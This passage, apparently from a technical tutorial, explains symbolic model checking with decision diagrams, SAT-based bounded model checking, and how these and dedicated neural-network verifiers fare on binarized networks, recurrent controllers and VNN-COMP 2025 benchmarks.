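The image of a set R is the set of all states that can follow some state in R. To compute it, the program first combines R(x) and T(x, x') with "and", which leaves the transitions that start in R. It then eliminates the bits of x one at a time. For each bit v, it replaces the current formula f with "f with v = 0, or f with v = 1". The resulting formula is true for x' if some state x in R has a transition to x'. Finally, the program renames x' to x, so that the image uses the same variables as R.

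Reachability analysis starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds the image:

R0 = initial states

R(i+1) = R(i) or image of R(i)

The set can only grow, and the number of states is finite, so two successive sets are eventually equal. That set contains exactly the reachable states. In the three-bit network, R0 is {001}. Its image is {010}, so R1 is {001, 010}. The image of R1 is again {001, 010}, so R2 equals R1 and the search stops. Combining this set with the bad state 111 by "and" gives the leaf 0, which proves the network safe for any number of steps. If the result were not 0, the program could pick a bad state from it and work backwards through the stored sets to find a counterexample.

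Each image step covers every state in the set at once, but the number of steps is still the distance to the farthest reachable state. A 32-bit counter that starts at zero needs more than four billion steps, even though every set along the way has a small diagram. Burch and colleagues describe iterative squaring, which reduces the number of rounds. It combines T with itself to get a relation for up to two steps, then four, then eight, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the distance. They warn that the diagrams for these combined relations are often too large to be practical. Dynamics models with a short time step can also need many image steps. For example, a tank that loses 2% of its water per step takes 35 steps to drop to half its level.

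### From 10^20 states to 10^120

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a family of simple processor pipelines. Each had four registers and three stages, which read two operands, computed a result and wrote it back. A bypass let the next instruction use a result before it reached the registers. They checked that the destination register received the correct result after the pipeline's delay and that all other registers kept their values.

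The registers had between 1 and 12 bits, and the pipelines could perform exclusive-or, addition or both. With 12 bits, a pipeline had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. The transition relation of the 8-bit exclusive-or version had 42,000 nodes, and checking it took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60, a 1980s workstation. The number of nodes in the relation grew linearly with the number of bits per register, while the number of states grew exponentially. The relation was roughly twice as large for a pipeline with both operations as for one with addition alone.

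One of those researchers, Kenneth McMillan, then built a model checker called SMV around the method and applied it to a commercial multiprocessor. In the thesis *Symbolic Model Checking*, McMillan (1992) reports subtle errors in the protocol for keeping the processors' local memories consistent. The errors occurred only after complicated sequences of events that random simulation would have been very unlikely to produce.

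Clarke, McMillan and colleagues (1996) reported in an overview of SMV that the method could exhaustively search up to 10^30 states in minutes, and that special techniques had raised the record beyond 10^120 states. By then, engineers and researchers had used SMV on the Futurebus+ cache protocol, the PCI bus, a railway signalling system, an aircraft controller and a medical monitoring system.

These records do not reliably predict what will work on another system. A system of 400 independent bits has about 2.6 × 10^120 states, yet the diagram for the set of all these states is the single leaf 1. Bryant reports verifying pipelines with more than 1,000 bits of register state, and so over 10^300 states, but by a more specialized method that relied on deterministic circuits and a specification covering only a fixed number of clock cycles. Bryant notes that general symbolic search could not handle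 systems of that size at the time.

### Why the pipeline diagrams stayed small

Burch and colleagues attribute the linear growth to the way information flows through the pipeline. They ordered the variables by bit position, starting with all the variables for position 1. Only the control bits and the addition's carry pass from one position to the next, and their number does not depend on register width. Each position therefore adds about the same number of nodes to the diagram.

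McMillan turned this into a general bound. Suppose the parts of a circuit stand in a line. At every point along the line, at most f wires run forward and at most r run backward. The diagram for a single output of the circuit then needs at most

n · 2^(f · 2^r)

nodes, where n is the number of inputs. An adder has f = 3 and r = 0 in Bryant's layout, so its top sum bit needs at most 8n nodes. The bound also covers transition relations, and rings count too, because a ring flattens into a line with wires in both directions. Backward wires are much more costly than forward ones, since their number appears in a double exponent.

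The diagram for the reachable states can be large even when the diagram for the transition relation is small. McMillan describes a circuit that reads a number, stores a copy and then rotates the original by an arbitrary number of places. Each part of the circuit communicates only with its neighbours, yet no variable order gives a compact diagram for the reachable states, because the diagram has to relate every rotation to the stored copy.

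Multiplication breaks the pattern even within a single step. Burch and colleagues warned that adding a multiply instruction to their pipelines would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable, because the amount of information passing between bit positions would no longer be constant. Bryant (1991), in *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions*, proved that the diagrams for the middle output bits of an integer multiplier grow at least exponentially with the number of bits, no matter how the variables are ordered.

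Most multiplications in a trained network are by a constant weight, which is easier for a decision diagram to represent than a product of two variables. If the diagram reads an input from its lowest bit upwards, it only has to keep track of a carry between 0 and w − 1 to multiply by a positive constant w. Bryant's bound applies where a network multiplies two computed values, as in the gates of many recurrent networks and the attention layers of transformers. Networks without such products can still have very large diagrams because they compute many sums at once.

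### What a layer of neurons does to a diagram

As in the three-bit network, a neuron with n binary inputs and weights of 1 and −1 checks whether at least k of n bits are 1, once the inputs with weight −1 are negated. The first i bits affect the result only through how many of them are 1. This count has i + 1 possible values, so the diagram has at most i + 1 nodes at the next level and at most n(n + 1)/2 in total.

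*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives a slightly tighter construction, a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. Each input of 1 moves down a row, and each input of 0 moves across a column. A path leaves the grid at the bottom once it has read k ones, and at the side once too few inputs remain to reach k. For the majority of three bits, the grid is 2 by 2 and has the same four nodes as before. For a neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392, it has 154,056 nodes, far fewer than the 2^784 possible inputs. The bound holds for a single neuron whatever the order of its inputs.

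The difficulty is that a transition relation has to describe all the neurons of a layer together. If m neurons read the same inputs, the diagram has to keep track of m counts. After i inputs there are at most (i + 1)^m combinations of counts, and never more than 2^i, because the i bits have only that many settings. In a layer with 100 inputs, the limits at the halfway point are:

| Neurons read together | Most combinations after 50 inputs |
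|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 2,601 |
| 4 | about 6.8 million |
| 8 | about 4.6 × 10^13 |
| 9 or more | about 1.1 × 10^15, or 2^50 |

With nine or more neurons, the bound is no better than listing every setting of the first 50 bits. The same is already true of the three-bit network and its first two bits. After those two inputs, its three neurons allow four combinations, and the diagram for its relation does distinguish all four if it tests the current bits first.

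These are upper limits, and particular layers can fall far below them. Two neurons with the same weights always have the same count. If each neuron reads only a few neighbouring bits, most counts are either finished or not yet started at any given point, and only the few in progress matter. Like the pipelines, such a layer has a bounded amount of information crossing each cut. A fully connected layer lacks this structure unless its weights happen to provide it.

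Keeping one small diagram per neuron avoids building the full relation, but the same problem usually arises in the image step, where the program has to combine the diagrams and eliminate the current bits. The program can eliminate a bit early if none of the remaining diagrams depend on it. In a fully connected layer, every neuron's diagram depends on every bit, so the program has to combine them all first. When only one component of McMillan's circuits moved at a time, the relation was an "or" of small relations, and the program could compute the image of each one separately. A neural network updates all its outputs at once, so its relation is an "and", and the program can't split the image computation this way.

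With arbitrary weights, even a single neuron can require a large diagram. With weights such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, every setting of the inputs gives a different partial sum, so there can be 2^i partial sums after i inputs. The remaining n − i inputs also limit the number of nodes at that level, because they can add only 2^(n−i) different amounts, and two partial sums need separate nodes only if adding one of these amounts puts them on different sides of the threshold. The two limits meet halfway through the inputs, at about 2^(n/2) nodes. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) cites a matching bound for real-valued weights.

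For whole-number weights, they give a bound proportional to n·W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Weights with a fixed number of decimal places can be scaled to whole numbers, but each additional decimal place makes W about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of precision on single neurons that told handwritten zeros from ones in images of 256 black or white pixels. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten runs ran out of memory. Rounding the weights therefore saves much space with little loss of accuracy, at least on an easy task, but the proof then holds only for the rounded network.

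### Compiling whole binarized networks

Zhang and colleagues built BDD4BNN, a tool that turns complete binarized networks into diagrams. It first converts each neuron into a condition of the form "at least k of these bits are 1", where k accounts for the bias and the usual normalization step. It then builds a small diagram for each condition, combines these into a relation for the layer, and joins the layers, considering only the inputs to each layer that the previous layer can produce. The result is one diagram per output class, which describes exactly the images the network assigns to that class.

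The experiments used 12 networks for recognizing handwritten digits, shrunk to between 9 and 784 black or white pixels. Each run had one processor core and an eight-hour limit, on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The results for all possible input images were as follows, with the sizes of the layers listed from input to output:

| Layers | Accuracy | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 20, 10 | 12.23% | 288 | about 0 s |
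| 16, 32, 10 | 28.63% | 18,864 | 0.78 s |
| 16, 64, 32, 10 | 25.14% | 17,636 | 28.21 s |
| 36, 15, 10, 10 | 27.12% | 152,830,875 | 10,924.51 s |
| 64, 10, 10 | 49.16% | – | over 8 hours |

The node counts are for the BDD manager, which stores all the diagrams of a run, so no single diagram is that large. Still, going from 16 to 36 inputs multiplied the number of nodes by about 8,000, even though the layer after the input had fewer neurons. The networks that BDD4BNN could compile in full also all performed poorly. The best recognized fewer than 30% of the digits, where guessing would get about 10%.

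Enumeration would also have handled networks of this size. A network with 36 input bits has about 69 billion possible inputs. At 144 million per second, the top speed of GPUexplore on other systems, a program could check them all in eight minutes, whereas the diagrams took three hours. An explicit reachability search on a 36-bit state could mark visited states in an array with one bit per state, which takes about 8.6 gigabytes. For fully connected networks, these experiments therefore give little evidence that diagrams make it possible to check whole state spaces that are too large to enumerate.

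### Small regions of the input space

BDD4BNN did much better when it only had to cover images close to a given one. Zhang and colleagues took ten test images and allowed up to r pixels to change. Eight networks with 64 to 784 inputs gave 80 cases for each r. The tool solved all of them up to r = 4, 75 for r = 5 and 48 for r = 6. The average times for five of the networks were:

| Layers | r = 4 | r = 5 | r = 6 |
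|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50, 10 | 109 s | 2,293 s | 17,811 s (5 timed out) |
| 100, 100, 10 | 653 s | 17,399 s (1 timed out) | all out of memory |
| 100, 50, 30, 30, 10 | 101 s | 1,910 s | 20,484 s (5 timed out) |
| 784, 30, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 7 s | 12 s | 238 s |
| 784, 50, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 17 s | 403 s | 11,058 s (1 timed out) |

Doubling the hidden layer from 50 to 100 neurons made the r = 5 runs more than seven times slower, while adding two layers of 30 neurons hardly changed the running time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer is probably the main factor. This fits the counting argument, in which the exponent is the number of neurons read together.

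Whether these times are impressive depends on how many images the region contains. Changing up to four of 100 pixels gives only about 4.1 million images, and an ordinary program could run such a small network on all of them in seconds. Changing up to six of 784 pixels gives about 3.2 × 10^14 images, which would take 26 days even at 144 million per second. BDD4BNN covered them exactly in four minutes for the network with 30 neurons in its first hidden layer, so in that case the diagrams had a clear advantage over running the network on every image.

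This is probably because most neurons in that layer cannot change their output within the region. With inputs of 1 and −1, flipping six pixels changes a neuron's sum by at most 12. A neuron with 784 inputs will often be further than that from its threshold, so its output is constant and needs no count. Anyone with a binarized network can check this in advance by counting the neurons whose sums are close enough to the threshold for their output to flip.

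For a dynamics model, this suggests starting from a small set of initial states and encoding the network only for the states that the search has reached. McMillan did something similar for a ring of circuits that share a resource, building at each step only the part of the transition relation that applied to newly found states. This used much less memory than building the whole relation at the start. The same approach should work for a network as long as the set of reachable states stays small or regular, but BDD4BNN does not test this because its networks are image classifiers whose output is never fed back in.

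One pass over a diagram also gives an exact count of the inputs for which it outputs 1. Zhang and colleagues used this to count misclassified images and compared the results with those of NPAQ, a SAT-based tool that estimates such counts. BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster on the cases both could solve. NPAQ's estimates were meant to fall within a set error margin with a probability of at least 80%, but only 89 of 115 (77%) did. For a dynamics model, the same kind of count could give the exact share of starting states that lead to a bad state within a given number of steps. A user who only wants to know whether any such state exists does not need the full diagram, and SAT encodings of binarized networks avoid building it.

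### Sentential decision diagrams

Shi and colleagues compiled networks into sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), a generalization of BDDs. A node in an SDD branches on formulas over a group of variables instead of on a single variable. SDDs can be exponentially smaller than BDDs for some functions, and programs can still combine two SDDs in time proportional to the product of their sizes.

The largest reported example is a network that takes images of 16 × 16 pixels, or 256 inputs, whereas BDD4BNN timed out at 64. The network distinguished zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy. Its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges and represents the network exactly on all 2^256 possible images.

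The network's wiring probably matters more here than the type of diagram. In this convolutional network, each first-layer neuron takes input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, and each second-layer neuron from a patch of 2 × 2 first-layer outputs, with patches spaced two places apart in both layers. Each of the nine second-layer outputs therefore depends on a block of 5 × 5 pixels, and neighbouring blocks share only one row or column. The final neuron combines the nine outputs into a yes-or-no answer. Very little information crosses any cut, and no neuron has more than nine inputs, so Shi and colleagues could compile the neurons exactly with real-valued weights.

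The size also varied between networks with the same wiring. Two networks that told ones from twos differed only in their random starting weights, but one had 98.18% accuracy and an SDD of 1,298 nodes, while the other had 96.93% accuracy and an SDD of 203 nodes. The SDDs also made it possible to calculate how many pixel changes it took to alter each network's answer. Averaged over all possible images, the number was 11.77 for the first network and 3.62 for the second. Training several copies of a network and compiling each is therefore an easy way to look for a smaller diagram, but the copy with the smallest diagram may not be the best one to deploy.

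A dynamics model is harder to compile than these single-output classifiers because it has as many output bits as state bits, and the image step has to keep all the outputs together. Local wiring still helps if the outputs are local too. A good candidate would be a model of a pipeline or a row of cells, in which each part's next state depends only on its neighbours.

### When to try it and how failure shows

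Below about 30 bits of state, explicit search is simpler and fast enough. Above that, diagrams are worth trying on networks with binary or very low-precision values in which each output depends on a few nearby state bits. They are also worth trying on wider networks if the starting region is small and most neurons cannot change their output within it. They are unlikely to help with a grid of cells as in the previous section, because the bounding method has to process every cell before the diagram can store the relation. The work therefore grows with the number of cells, even if the diagram is compact.

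A user can test for the required structure without any BDD software. The user chooses an order for the input bits, cuts it in the middle, and generates 10,000 random settings of the first half. The user then computes the partial sums of all the neurons in the layer for each setting and counts the distinct combinations across all the settings. If there are only a few hundred, the diagram is probably narrow at the cut, but if nearly all 10,000 are different, its width there may be close to exponential. The test can overestimate the width, since different partial sums sometimes lead to the same outputs for every setting of the second half. Repeating it with a few other orders and cuts takes little time.

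The next test is to build the relation one output bit at a time, starting with the diagram for a single bit. On a suitable network, each output adds a similar number of nodes. If each output multiplies the total instead, the program will run out of memory after a few more outputs, and the only remedies are a better variable order, a smaller region or a different technique. Many BDD packages can reorder the variables automatically during a run, but reordering does not change the counting bound for a fully connected layer with weights of 1 and −1.

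Even if the relation fits in memory, the search can fail later if the diagram for the reachable set keeps growing. Diagrams are often largest in the middle of a search and shrink before the end, so growth over the first few steps does not show that the search will fail. If a run stops early after completing k image steps without finding a bad state, it still shows that the network is safe for k steps from every initial state, but does not establish safety at step k + 1.

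## Searching for a violation within a fixed number of steps

A decision diagram has to represent every reachable state, even if the user only wants to know whether a bad state is among them. Bounded model checking (BMC) checks only whether the system can reach a bad state within k steps. The user writes this as one formula and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. Any such values describe a path to a bad state. If the solver proves that there are none, the system is safe for k steps. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced the method in 1999, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*.

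### The formula

Let I(s) be true for initial states, B(s) for bad states, and T(s, t) whenever t can follow s. Each step gets its own copy of the state variables, from s0 to sk, and the formula is

I(s0) and T(s0, s1) and … and T(s(k−1), sk) and [B(s0) or B(s1) or … or B(sk)]

The part before the bracket requires s0 to sk to form a path from an initial state, and the bracketed part requires at least one of those states to be bad. The formula's length grows in proportion to k, while the number of paths it covers can grow exponentially. Users usually start with k = 0 and increase it by one each time, so the first counterexample they find is a shortest one.

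Suppose the three-bit network starts in state 001, the bad state is 100 and k = 1. The formula has six variables, three for each of the two states. The first state is 001, which isn't bad, so the second would have to be 100. But the first bit of the second state is the majority of 0, 0 and 1, which is 0. No values satisfy the formula, so the network can't reach 100 within one step.

Some properties fail only on infinite paths, such as "the system eventually reaches its goal". BMC handles these by looking for a path whose last state leads back to an earlier one, because the system can then repeat the loop forever. Biere and colleagues give the example of a three-bit shift register that should be empty after three shifts. A design mistake feeds in a 1 at each shift instead of a 0, so a register full of ones stays full, which is a loop of a single state.

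### How a SAT solver searches

A SAT solver works on a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables or negated variables with "or", and all the clauses must be true at once. The majority vote of a, b and c takes six clauses. Three force the result to 1 if two inputs are 1, and three force it to 0 if two inputs are 0. One step of the three-bit network therefore takes 18 clauses, and k steps take 18k.

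The solver spends most of its time on propagation. If all but one part of a clause is false, the remaining part must be true, and setting it may force further values. When no more values are forced, the solver guesses the value of another variable. Eventually, either every variable has a value or some clause is entirely false, which is a conflict. After a conflict, the solver works out which earlier values caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. It then backtracks, undoing guesses, possibly many at once, until the new clause forces a different value.

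A question about the three-bit network shows all of this on a small scale. Can any state other than 111 move to 111 in one step? With the next state fixed at 111, the remaining clauses are:

- x1 or x2
- x1 or x3
- x2 or x3
- x1 or not x2
- x1 or not x3
- x2 or not x3
- not x2 or x3
- not x1 or not x2 or not x3

Suppose the solver guesses x1 = 0. The first clause forces x2 = 1 and the fourth forces x2 = 0, a conflict that depends only on x1. The solver learns the one-variable clause "x1", undoes the guess and sets x1 to 1 for good. Next it guesses x2 = 0. The third clause forces x3 = 1 and the sixth forces x3 = 0, so it learns "x2". With x1 and x2 both 1, the seventh clause forces x3 = 1, which breaks the last clause. There is no guess left to undo, so the answer is no. Two guesses were enough to rule out seven states. (The answer also shows that the network can never enter 111 from outside,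 however long it runs, which is the idea behind k-induction.)

The solver stores the original clauses, one partial assignment and the clauses it has learned, rather than a set of reachable states. It can delete old learned clauses if memory runs short, so memory use stays modest, but the running time can still be exponential. Modern solvers restart often and tend to guess variables that took part in recent conflicts.

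### Results on processors and programs

According to Biere and colleagues, model checkers based on BDDs could usually handle hundreds of state variables, while SAT solvers could handle formulas with thousands of variables. Their SAT-based method also didn't need a variable order. In some of their examples, it instantly found an error in a design whose initial states the BDD tool couldn't represent.

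*Verifying Safety Properties of a PowerPC Microprocessor Using Symbolic Model Checking* (Biere, Clarke and colleagues, 1999) reports an industrial test on 20 properties that Motorola's designers had written for five control circuits, each with between 209 and 371 one-bit memory elements. The BDD-based model checker SMV had an hour per property and finished one of the 20. The SAT solvers, limited to 15 minutes per run, found counterexamples to 12 properties, each in less than a second and with at most 5 megabytes of memory. For the other eight, they ruled out violations up to bounds of between 4 and 20 steps.

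None of the 12 counterexamples was longer than two steps, and all of them seem to have relied on inputs that the rest of the processor would never produce, because the model left the inputs unconstrained. For three of the eight remaining properties, the search got no further than four steps. Other researchers objected that BDD tools could handle circuits of this size, that nobody had tuned SMV carefully, and that the speed might come from the bound on the number of steps and not from SAT solving. Later work on the memory system of an Alpha processor gave stronger evidence. BMC took minutes to find real bugs that appeared only after many steps, while a state-of-the-art BDD tool took days.

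Biere and colleagues also shortened the formulas by leaving out irrelevant variables. Checking for a bad state at step k requires only the bits that define "bad", the bits at step k − 1 that affect those, and so on back to the start. Compared with a simpler method that keeps the same variables at every step, this cut the average formula from 1,801 variables to 1,023 for one step, but only from 31,529 to 30,288 for 20 steps, because nearly every remaining bit affects the result given enough time. In a fully connected network, each output depends on every input, so the saving is limited to the last step.

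CBMC, a tool that Clarke, Kroening and Lerda released in 2004, applies the same idea to software written in C. It copies the body of each loop k times, gives every assignment a fresh variable, and translates the arithmetic into bits. It also checks whether any loop could run more than k times. If none can, the result covers the whole program. SAT solvers have improved a great deal since then, and many can now handle formulas from hardware and software with millions of variables.

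### When a bounded search is a full proof

If a search finds no violation within k steps, one could usually still occur at a later step. The search proves that no violation can occur after any number of steps if k reaches the completeness threshold, a depth within which a violation must appear if one exists. For a safety property, it is enough to search to the depth of the farthest reachable state, measured by the shortest path from an initial state.

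In the three-bit network, every state either stays fixed or swaps with one partner, so every reachable state is at most one step from the starting state. The earlier check showed that 100 is not reachable from 001 within one step, so the single-step formula is enough to prove that the network never reaches 100 from 001.

*Experimental Analysis of Different Techniques for Bounded Model Checking* (2003) notes that the threshold may be too large for a SAT-based search to reach. For the 32-bit counter of the previous section, it is more than four billion steps. Finding the threshold is also difficult, because it depends on the reachable states, which the user doesn't know. A solver can find an upper limit by looking for a path of k + 1 steps with no repeated state. If there is none, k steps are enough. This limit can be far above the threshold. If every one of 2^n states can follow every other,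 the threshold is 1, but a path can visit all 2^n states before it repeats one.

With real numbers, there may be no threshold. The unit x' = ReLU(0.5x + 0.5), used earlier to show the effect of rounding, visits a new state at every step. In 32-bit arithmetic, its violation occurs at step 25, so a search of 24 steps would miss it. The threshold doesn't matter when the property covers only a fixed period. If a car has to stop within three seconds and the model predicts in steps of a tenth of a second, k = 30 covers the full three seconds.

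### How bounds remove case splits

Unrolling a network with N ReLUs for k steps gives up to kN case splits. Bound propagation can reduce this number by carrying lower and upper bounds for every unit from one step to the next. As with a single step, only undecided ReLUs, whose bounds allow both positive and negative inputs, need a split.

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) give a small example with a memory value z that starts at 0. At each step the network reads two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and computes

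y1 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

z' = ReLU(y1 − y2 + z)

The sum x1 + x2 is never negative, so y2 needs no split. Three steps then have six splits instead of nine, which lowers the number of combinations from 512 to 64.

Suppose the user wants to prove that z never exceeds 2. In fact z stays at 0, because y1 − y2 is never positive. It equals −2x1 if x2 is at least x1, and −(x1 + x2) otherwise. Interval arithmetic only puts y1 between 0 and 1 and y2 between 0 and 2, which would allow z to rise by 1 at every step. Linear bounds reduce this to 0.5 per step by replacing y1 with the straight line (x2 − x1 + 1)/2, which is never below y1.

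| Step | Highest z, intervals | Highest z, linear bounds | True highest z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Interval bounds prove the property for two steps, and linear bounds prove it for four. Each step starts from bounds that are already too wide and widens them further. More ReLUs then have inputs that could be positive or negative, so the later steps need the case splits that bound propagation removed in the early ones.

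Splitting a single ReLU solves this problem. If the verifier treats the cases x2 ≥ x1 and x2 < x1 separately, y1 is exactly linear in each, and the linear bounds show that z doesn't rise in either. This is the basic step in branch and bound, in which the verifier computes bounds, splits an undecided ReLU if they are too loose, and computes tighter bounds for each half. The method works well if a few splits are enough, but in the worst case it has to try every combination of cases.

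### Agents with memory over several steps

Hosseini and colleagues applied these ideas to simulated control tasks in which a trained network chooses the actions. The networks are recurrent, so they carry a memory from one step to the next. In model checking, this memory is part of the state. The specifications use linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what holds "always", "eventually" or "after t steps".

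The program tries bound propagation first. If that fails, it passes the unrolled constraints to a mixed-integer solver, leaving out every split that the bounds have settled. RNSVerify, an older tool, unrolls the network into an ordinary one without memory. One experiment tested whether the tilt of a simulated moon lander stays below a given angle after t steps. The lander's controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units.

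| Steps | RNSVerify | Mixed-integer solver alone | Solver with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Bounds alone were enough to answer the question almost instantly for one and two steps, and for one of the three angles at three steps. From four steps on, every case needed the solver. Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain from adding bounds as about an order of magnitude for larger numbers of steps, but at ten steps it is a factor of 3.5 to 4.1. The gain over RNSVerify is much larger.

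A second task was to swing a pendulum upright, and the property to check was that it eventually gets there. A violation is a loop in which the pendulum is never upright. Bounds include states the system never visits, so they can't show that such a loop exists, and the solver had to find one without them. The search went up to 20 steps. For a network with two recurrent layers of ten units, three of the four checks timed out after 10,000 seconds. In a third task, where two or four agents had to move to landmarks, the running time grew almost exponentially over nine steps.

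The networks in these experiments were controllers, and physical equations described the motion. Hosseini and colleagues replaced those equations with piecewise-linear approximations, so the results hold for the approximated motion. A dynamics model made of ReLUs is already piecewise linear and would not need this replacement, but it would add more ReLUs, and therefore more splits, to every step.

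### Exact SAT encodings of binarized networks

For binarized networks, a SAT solver can do the whole job without real arithmetic. Narodytska and colleagues published an exact encoding in 2017 and used it to check whether small changes to an image could alter a classifier's answer. A chain of counters turns each neuron's test for at least t ones among its n inputs into clauses. Let c(i, j) be true if at least j of the first i inputs are 1. Then

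c(i, j) = c(i−1, j) or [xi and c(i−1, j−1)]

and the neuron's output is c(n, t). A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs about 5,000 of these extra variables. A layer of 100 such neurons needs about 500,000, and 20 steps need about 10 million. That is a large formula, but its size is simply the sum of its parts, whereas a decision diagram may have to track every combination of the neurons' counts.

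A formula that fits in memory can still take too long to solve. SAT solvers are good at following chains of forced values, and counters produce few of them. An "and" gate outputs 0 as soon as one input is 0, but a neuron that needs 50 ones out of 100 inputs stays undecided until the solver has fixed at least 50 of them. Clause learning is also weak at counting arguments. Proving from the usual clauses that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes requires a number of learned clauses that grows exponentially with n.

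### Controllers and network code

The tool whiRL 1.0 (Eliyahu et al., 2021) applied BMC to trained controllers for computer systems. It unrolls the controller's network for k steps and passes the result to a solver for ReLU constraints. The controllers set the sending rate of internet traffic, chose the quality of streamed video, and scheduled jobs on a cluster. The tool proved some basic requirements and found specific violations of others. A typical requirement for internet traffic is that the sender doesn't stay at its lowest rate while the connection is excellent. As with the PowerPC circuits, the value of a violation depends on whether the surrounding system could produce its inputs.

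Software checkers analyze the program that runs the network, so they can catch rounding errors, overflow and coding mistakes that a check of the idealized network misses. The loops in such a program run a fixed number of times, which suits a tool like CBMC. The arithmetic is difficult because multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 576 one-bit products, nine times as many as for two 8-bit numbers.

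Manino and colleagues released NeuroCodeBench, a collection of test problems, in 2023. It contains 32 networks written in plain C and 607 properties to check. Existing software checkers did poorly on it, partly because they didn't fully support C's mathematical functions. A second version, from 2025, has 912 problems, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. Eight checkers solved 11% of them on average and gave wrong answers on about 3%. These tools usually can't check a network of realistic size yet, although they can check individual layers and activation functions.

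### What dedicated network verifiers can solve

Tools built specially for neural networks are much further along. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) compare seven of them on 25 sets of problems. Each problem gives a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and asks whether some input breaks the condition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics card and combines them with branch and bound. Its results on a selection of the problem sets were:

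| Problem set | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with learned quadrotor dynamics | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Networks rewritten to be harder | 13,000 to 625,000 | 171 of 220 |
| Binarized networks for traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 43 of 45 |
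| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It solved little more than three fifths of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The number of undecided ReLUs, those whose sign is uncertain, matters more. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites networks so that more of their ReLUs are undecided. The rewritten networks compute the same functions but are harder to verify.

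When researchers first published the collision-avoidance problems, some took days to solve and some didn't finish. Three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Results on the binarized traffic-sign networks are less encouraging. All 43 solved cases were violations, so nobody proved any of these networks safe around an image, and no other tool solved any of the cases.

The runner-up, NeuralSAT, applies clause learning to ReLUs. It guesses whether a ReLU is active, uses bounds to detect when a combination of guesses is impossible, and learns a clause that excludes that combination. One problem set encodes ordinary SAT problems with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks. NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN and CORA solved all 100 problems, while the other four tools solved between 10 and 59.

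The quadrotor problems are the closest to a neural dynamics model, because a small trained network predicts the motion. They are also among the smallest in the competition, and only α,β-CROWN solved any of them. The verifier must check whether a certain measure of distance from the target decreases in a single step. Unrolling a network over several steps makes it deeper, and VNN-COMP 2025 has no problem set for unrolled networks. The collision-avoidance networks have six layers, and a dynamics model of that depth would have 120 layers when unrolled over 20 steps.

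### Wrong answers

Some of the tools' answers were wrong, but the number depends on how strictly one checks counterexamples, because rounding can make the same input break a condition on one machine and just satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the main part of the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that came within 0.000001 of a violation.

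| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox samples inputs and offers no guarantee when it reports that a network is safe, so its errors are expected. The other tools' errors are more serious. SoundnessBench is a set of 50 problems in which every network has a counterexample that is hard to find. CORA reported that the network was safe in 18 of these problems, and NeuralSAT did so in 12.

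The count without tolerance is almost certainly too low. On the image classifiers with 100 classes, NNV reported that 190 of 200 cases were safe, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 29. The two tools therefore contradict each other on at least 19 cases, yet the strict scoring gave both full credit. NNV can use a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the contradictions. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both of these problem sets, so its clean record on them is weaker evidence than it looks.

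A reported violation is much easier to trust than a reported proof, because the user can run the network on the counterexample and see whether it reaches a bad state.

### Does BMC transfer best?

BMC arguably carries over to neural networks better than the other techniques from hardware. It works on any network that can be written as constraints, without needing interchangeable components, separate modules or a good variable order. The formula grows only in proportion to the number of units and steps. Researchers have used BMC on recurrent controllers, where decision diagrams are of little use.

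The formula can be written without relying on the system's structure, but a solver still needs structure to solve it efficiently. On circuits, a few guesses often force thousands of other values. In a trained network this happens only if most units are already decided, which usually requires a small set of initial states, few steps or special training. Gradient search is also a stronger alternative on networks than on circuits, because networks respond smoothly enough to their inputs that a program can follow the gradient towards a bad state. This often finds violations in seconds. A solver is most useful for finding violations that gradient search misses and for showing that there are none within the step limit.

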